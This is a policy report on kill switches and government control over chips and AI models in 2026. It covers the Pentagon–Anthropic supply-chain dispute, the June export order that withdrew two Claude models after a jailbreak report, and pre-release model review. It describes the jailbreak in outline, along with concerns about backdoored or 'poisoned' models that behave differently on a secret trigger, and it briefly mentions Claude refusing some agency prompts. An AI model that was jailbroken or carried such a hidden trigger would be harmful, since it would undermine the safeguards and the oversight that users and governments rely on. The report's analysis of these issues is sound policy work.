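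The main American semiconductor industry association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that, by Foster's account, Nvidia never put this in writing. It also reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is plausible but has no independent confirmation.

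In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could use to monitor their GPUs and that could report which country the GPUs were in. Nvidia again wrote that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" and, according to a CNBC report reposted by Vietnam Star, said the new software couldn't disable chips either. This was consistent with what Reber had written in August, but the software made it harder to argue that tracking chips was infeasible.

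Huizenga offered the June 2026 text as an amendment to the next defense bill. In July, Senate leaders planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. By November the Senate's version contained all three, but the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

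Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang resigned on 12 November because of reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The scandal made lawmakers less willing to rely on Nvidia's assurances, but it did not change the technical case for location verification.

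On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the company presented this as a way to combat smuggling. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and Nvidia would also inspect some sites in person. Nvidia did not disclose what would happen to a customer who refused. It had campaigned against government-mandated controls but was now imposing its own location check, which still couldn't turn a chip off.

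The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Her sources said that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills. As of 4 December Congress had not released or passed the final package, so the disclaimer about kill switches could still change.

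Foster already planned to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose requiring licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. The effect would depend largely on details such as who could revoke a license and whether an unlicensed chip could still work offline. But a chip that needs continuing permission to work is much closer to having a kill switch than one that only reports its location. The proposal also gives some support to critics who worried that location verification would be a first step.

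## January to July 2026: two disputes over who could switch off Anthropic's models

The dispute over chips was mostly about controls that nobody had built yet. In 2026, two disputes involving Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, arose over AI models already in use. In the first, the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In the second, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

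### The Pentagon's accusation

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

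The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the negotiations broke down. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that his other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would shut it out of military work by designating it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to the military.

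At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. It was the first of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The government's personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude that day, and other agencies soon did the same, so in this dispute government officials were the ones who abruptly cut off government users.

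Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during a combat operation. He also wrote of possible "backdoors"; a backdoor that could disable a model in use would also be a kill switch. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

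### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a declaration of his own that once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it has no access to that copy. Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see what military users type. Claude Gov includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything.

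Anthropic also has to train a new model to change Claude's behavior, and can't send a small update overnight, as Apple might for a phone. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone approves it for use, while the old one keeps running.

In the commercial version of Claude, by contrast, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use as it happens. Government lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version, and the court found no sign that the agency thought anyone had acted maliciously.

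Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had an obvious interest in the case. However, the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, so if Anthropic had access to them, the government could presumably have shown it. The government offered no evidence to contradict him. By 24 March Michael had filed a second declaration, which no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version.

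That argument is harder to dismiss, because a model could behave well in every test and badly when it received a secret signal, much like the hidden circuits that the Pentagon feared in 2008. But any company's model carries this risk, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. A poisoned replacement would also make a poor kill switch, because Anthropic would have to train it, get it past the Pentagon's testers and persuade the military to install it.

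Michael had a more practical complaint about the contract. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond either of the two limits. If that is accurate, the military's objection is understandable, because an officer in the middle of an operation may not have time to call. But the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and Claude Gov would have kept running whether or not anyone called. Anthropic could have gone to court or declined to supply the next model, but either would have taken much longer than switching a model off.

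### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The first, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that an American supplier openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. It also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Part of the evidence was an email that Michael sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 March, one day after Hegseth formally designated the company a sabotage risk. Michael wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

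The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

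The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. So neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to switch off a model in use. The remaining possibility was that Claude would refuse a task because of its training. Such a refusal is closer to the interlock in a car than to a kill switch, because it comes from the model's design and nobody has to intervene. The Pentagon can also test for refusals before it installs a model, although it can't test every situation.

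On the majority's reading, any company that decides what its product won't do could be manipulating that product. The Pentagon must still find a significant risk to national security before it can act, but it has a lot of discretion in doing so. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

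The designation under the broader law remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

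### From the release to the shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On 9 June, while that litigation was under way, Anthropic released two versions of a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

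Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

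Bracy summarizes a Politico account of the "whirlwind 24 hours" that followed, with tense calls involving Amodei and senior officials. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nobody has published a timetable of the calls. According to the government, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

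Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

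The order was almost certainly in writing. Anthropic mentioned a letter in its statement on the day, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026), a law firm's commentary, claims that there was no written order, only verbal notice. The mistake may come from another line in the statement, where Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

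It's less clear how long the company had to comply. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which would have set the deadline at 6:51 p.m. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and doesn't mention a deadline. Both could be true if officials granted a short grace period by phone. Anthropic's version is probably safer to repeat, because the company had the letter and the law firm doesn't say where its figure came from.

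### Why everyone lost access

The government barred one group of people from using the models, and Anthropic could not tell that group from other users. As Anthropic described it, the order did not require the company to turn the models off, a point CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) also makes.

Suppose a French engineer and an American engineer share an office in Boston, pay with American bank cards and connect through the same network. Anthropic could guess from this that they are in the United States, but the order depended on citizenship, which the company had no reliable way to check in real time. The only sure way to block the French engineer was to block every customer, including the American.

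No official needed access to Anthropic's servers, because the government gave the order and a private company carried it out. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 worked the same way but involved more than one company.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone. It quotes officials who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Given those remarks, officials probably wanted Fable off the market and chose export controls because they were available. But they may not have thought about how Anthropic would check anyone's nationality, and no public document shows what they expected.

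### The likely legal basis

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules it uses to restrict exports of advanced chips.

These regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and sharing information can count as an export even if it never leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian employee, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

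Commerce can impose a new restriction by publishing a rule and inviting comments, but that takes time. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for a particular product. The department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the June control as a license requirement too. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, have applied for permission to keep serving foreign users, but it could hardly have done so on a Friday evening.

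Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what the government counted as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest fit, since they are the technology itself. But Fable's customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost nobody else.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, while a translated letter would not. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the two.
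- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but it has the weakest support in law. Export controls have not traditionally applied when a foreigner uses software running on an American company's servers.

In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered this, so its passage suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt.

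The order may also have differed from the ordinary deemed-export rule by covering lawful permanent residents of the United States. They are foreign nationals, but the rule does not apply to them, and Anthropic's description of the order doesn't mention an exception for them.

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue. Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, challenged it in court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government lifted the controls soon after the suit became public, which may have left the court with little to decide.

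### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In his account, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model. Sacks said the company refused, putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and that the government used export controls reluctantly.

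Anthropic described the same finding as narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that companies could hardly release new models if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model.

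The company later published its own test results. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model the company tested, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities.

If those results are right, blocking Fable did little to keep this capability from hackers. The tests don't fully address the government's worry, though, because a technique that gets past a safeguard once might get past it again for something worse. Officials may have cared more about that than about the bugs in the demonstration. Anthropic says that the technique gave no access to the model's special abilities. It also says that the AI testing center at the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tested both the original and the improved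 safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of how dangerous the jailbreak was over the government's, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published very little of its own. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter, arguing that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems and that no real risk justified it.

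The government has a stronger case on what happened before the order. Sacks and unnamed officials say that Anthropic turned down a request to act voluntarily, and Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its two posts about the order. But the company needed new training to block the technique and could hardly have finished that during a day of phone calls, so the request may in practice have been to withdraw the model.

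The ongoing fight with the Pentagon also made people suspicious of the government's motives. Hegseth celebrated the order, saying it proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on similarly capable models from other companies. Later that month it did ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, but this request was much milder than the order to Anthropic, which took effect immediately.

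### The return of access

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order. On 26 June the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

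The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a voluntary security standard.

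According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Next Web writes that his department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to the commitments. Anthropic calls the commitments partly a continuation of existing work, and it had already let the government test its models. Still, it was under considerable pressure to agree because its best products were off the market during the negotiations.

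Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would rate jailbreaks on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about on 12 June, though the scores would be more convincing if they came from people outside the companies.

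### Was it a global kill switch?

Rozenshtein wrote that the practical effect of the June order was "a global kill switch". The table applies the five questions to that order and to the power the Pentagon said Anthropic had.

| Question | Anthropic's alleged switch in Claude Gov | The June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds it? | Anthropic, according to the Pentagon; nobody at Anthropic, according to the unrebutted evidence | The Commerce Department had the legal power; Anthropic had the controls |
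| What triggers it? | Supposedly, a disagreement over how the military used Claude | Officials' judgment that a jailbreak was dangerous, under no published standard |
| What does it reach? | Only new versions that the Pentagon chooses to install | Foreign users of two models on paper; every user in practice |
| How fast does it act? | Only after Anthropic trains a new model and the Pentagon tests and installs it | Within hours |
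| What state does it leave behind? | The installed model keeps running | Both models offline but intact, with older models still available |

The two cases ended so differently mainly because of where the models ran. The Pentagon and its contractors had their own copies of Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not access, while Fable was a hosted model.

The June order resembled an emergency stop in some ways. A single action by officials made two models unavailable worldwide the same evening, and no court had to approve it first. The models stayed off until officials lifted the controls. The restart was also similar, because lifting the controls did not turn the models back on, and Anthropic had to restore the service itself.

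Foreign politicians saw the order this way. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced AI model. European governments and companies were already worried about an American "kill switch" over the technology they rent from the United States, and the order gave them a concrete example.

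But the phrase "global kill switch" makes the government's control sound more direct than it was. The order worked because Anthropic, an American company with a lot to lose, obeyed it. It applied to two models, and customers could go back to older ones or use a competitor's. An emergency stop is also meant to be safe to press without thinking, but this order took a tool away from people who were using it to protect computer systems, and people still disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. Rozenshtein used the phrase to describe the order's practical effect, and he went on to argue that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so.

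The order also cut off everyone only because Anthropic didn't know its customers' nationalities. During the shutdown, it updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it builds a reliable check, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would then keep their access, but the government might face less pressure at home to restore everyone else's.

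## May to December 2026: government review of new models and whether it is a kill switch

The June order removed two AI models already in use. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was setting up a process for reviewing new models before release. Participation was officially voluntary, but critics argued that officials had gained the power to stop any model they disliked.

### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

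In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies could test it, under a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic then wanted to give more companies access, and the White House refused. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this an order in one place and a refusal in another. He doubted that the White House had any legal say, but Anthropic complied. He couldn't tell whether officials were guarding a dangerous tool or punishing the European Union, which had been pressing for its main companies to get access.

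Mowshowitz cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought this refusal did little harm but worried about the precedent. Chilson argued that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favor companies with good connections. Mowshowitz added that companies can't plan around informal decisions.

The White House had limited how far Mythos could spread, but it hadn't switched anything off. Companies already in the program could keep using the model.

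### Voluntary testing and the plan to vet models

The government could already test models at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. On 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them, so all the major American developers now took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models.

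Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains. This lets the testers see what the model could do for somebody who got past its protections. But a bad result had no legal consequence, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

The day before the new agreements, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering going further, with an executive order that would set up a group of technology executives and officials to work out how the government could vet models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one option, in which intelligence and cybersecurity officials would oversee the review but would not necessarily be able to block a model. The Times also described Britain as having such a system, but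 Mowshowitz pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree to it.

Congress had passed up an earlier chance to create a formal system. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, a bill to set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. It would have given companies an office to deal with and a written law to argue about, neither of which they had in 2026.

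The White House had drafted an executive order by May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump rejected the draft after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a blog post critical of the order, said the reduction was probably a good change because some AI products last less than 90 days.

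### What the executive order provides

Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon 60 days to design the review. The Pentagon was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking.

The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The order doesn't define the term, but it bases the decision on a classified test of how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would presumably not qualify, though CAISI could still test it for biological weapons risks under its own agreements. The order doesn't specify who examines a covered model and refers only to giving "the Federal Government"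 access.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as news reports often said. The government helps to select these partners, which can include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public could wait longer than 30 days. If a developer gave officials a model on 1 September, gave it to partners on 1 October and let them use it for three weeks, everyone else would get it on 22 October.

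The order does not mention open-weight models, so it neither covers them expressly nor exempts them.

A company that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order and faces no penalty under it. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Much like the disclaimer about kill switches in the Chip Security Act, this clause rules out only one source of authority. Some summaries overstate this. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, writes that the order "explicitly forbids" mandatory licensing. Another clause preserves all the powers that departments already have by law, including export controls. A third provides that nobody can enforce the order in court.

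So when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days later, it went against the spirit of the order but probably not its text. Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c) even if the text had been clearer.

### The classified framework

At the start of August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

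Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from three people who spoke to the news site Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays their account that the framework is voluntary and covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, while open-weight models are exempt. The review lasts 30 days, during which the model is kept in a secure environment. Both the tests and the framework are classified.

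Blaze Media adds that the developer's own employees have limited use of the model during those 30 days. The order contains no such restriction. The report is a second-hand account of anonymous sources and deserves caution, but if it is accurate, the review could interrupt work inside the company as well as delay a release.

The reported exemption for open-weight models is odd as a safety measure, because early review matters most for models that nobody can withdraw later. One practical reason may be that Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models, would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA first, but that doesn't explain exempting American models.

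By September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers. A company that knows what the government is looking for can prepare for the test better than smaller competitors that have to guess.

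The government could probably publish more without helping hackers. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have publicly stated for decades how long an encryption key or how fast a computer had to be before controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI by publishing the level of ability that triggers a review. This is harder than counting the bits in a key, since a skill like hacking has no natural unit, but companies would at least know roughly whether a model would be reviewed.

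The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments. Sharing with foreign governments matters to Britain, which relies on early access for its own testing.

The administration's next public step, on a separate track, was a meeting on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced would let officials block a model. By then Democrats had won majorities in both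 houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### The case for calling review a kill switch

Few of the prominent critics used "kill switch" for the review itself. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked after the June order whether the government now had a "kill-switch" for American AI labs. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, also used the term for that order. Mowshowitz preferred "prior restraint" and Adam Conner "de facto licensing". But their arguments support a case for calling the review a kill switch.

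The simplest argument for calling the review a kill switch is that anyone who can withhold permission can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model to a small group of partners instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. For those 12 days, ordinary customers had no more access to the model than if OpenAI had launched it and officials had then shut it down, although nobody had come to depend on it.

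Conner also argues that the government could hardly call its request voluntary two weeks after it had used export controls on OpenAI's main rival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument from the right, describing the order as an involuntary system of preapproval. Kristian Stout had welcomed the order's voluntary approach on the day Trump signed it, but warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that secret benchmarks could turn that approach into gatekeeping.

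The timing makes Conner's explanation likely, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was afraid. A company might agree to a short delay because it shares the government's worry about hacking or wants to keep a good customer. De Mooy guesses that companies found it easier to comply than to resist, which could be true with or without a threat.

The critics' third complaint is secrecy. As with hidden circuits in chips, it makes abuse hard for critics to prove and hard for honest officials to disprove. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democratic one, or holding up one company's model while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,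 Londoño (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected speech.

CEPA complains that review gave Anthropic no protection. American and British officials had both examined Fable 5 before its release, yet three days after launch the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users. CEPA overstates this slightly when it writes that the government had "cleared" the model, because CAISI's tests had no pass mark and nobody needed clearance. But a company that cooperates would reasonably expect officials to raise objections before launch. In this case, the order was prompted by a jailbreak that surfaced after launch, which even a thorough review might have missed.

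This last argument is as much a reason against calling the review a kill switch as for it. R Street called the June order the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. But preclearance happens before release, and Fable was already out. The review gave officials information, but their power to stop the model came from export controls. Those fall under a different law, and the Commerce Department could have used them even if the review had never existed.

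### The case against

Defenders of review can first point out that testers gather information. CAISI ran more than 40 assessments with no public sign that any had stopped a release, and Mowshowitz, who worried about much of the administration's plan, thought such testing had not slowed releases appreciably. Britain's institute works the same way. Officials who learn in advance that a model can break into hospital computers can warn the hospitals, even if they have no authority over the model.

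Review also normally comes before release, when there is no running service to stop. That makes it more like a breath-test interlock, which keeps a car from starting, than an emergency stop. If officials wrongly hold back a new model for a month, its developer loses sales and customers keep using the old one, whereas wrongly shutting down a model that companies have built into their work stops that work.

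A review need not include any power to block, and the text of the executive order includes none, though that may change. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. A later law could attach a power to block to that test.

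The defenders' most familiar argument is the comparison with medicines and aircraft. In the United States, new drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and new types of airliner need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People complain that these agencies are slow but don't usually call them kill switches.

That may be partly because aviation has its own word, "grounding", for stopping a product in use. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The sudden government order stopped the use of a product that airlines relied on every day, and it lasted about 20 months. The FAA let aircraft already in the air fly on to their destinations. People might well have called the order a kill switch if the FAA had regulated software.

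The FDA and the FAA also work under statutes, with published standards and ways to appeal. The comparison is therefore a good argument for a review system that Congress might create, but a weaker one for a classified system that a president created alone.

### The complaint that review is too weak

Hatheway objected to the reported plan for the opposite reason. She argued that examining a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a process designed with the companies under review would not be independent. CAISI describes itself as the industry's main contact in government, and most people able to evaluate the best models work for the companies that make them. She wanted a network of publicly or philanthropically funded laboratories to test models before and after release and publish the findings.

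The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the executive order could miss a dangerous model: its developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The framework's reported exemption for open-weight models would add a fourth.

Some of the same facts worried both groups of critics. The review offers the public little protection if companies can ignore it, but if they are afraid to ignore it, officials have a power that Congress never defined. A review with published standards and a limited power to block would answer both complaints better than the present arrangement.

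Dario Amodei proposed something like this on 10 June, two days before the export order. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the FAA as his model. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the system
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

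The government could then "block or deter" a model that the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous. Amodei also writes in the essay that the government should be able to reverse a release. He would limit the power to those four risks and require protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say what that protection would be. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework published with the essay, also calls for enforcement "with teeth" while warning against overly broad powers.

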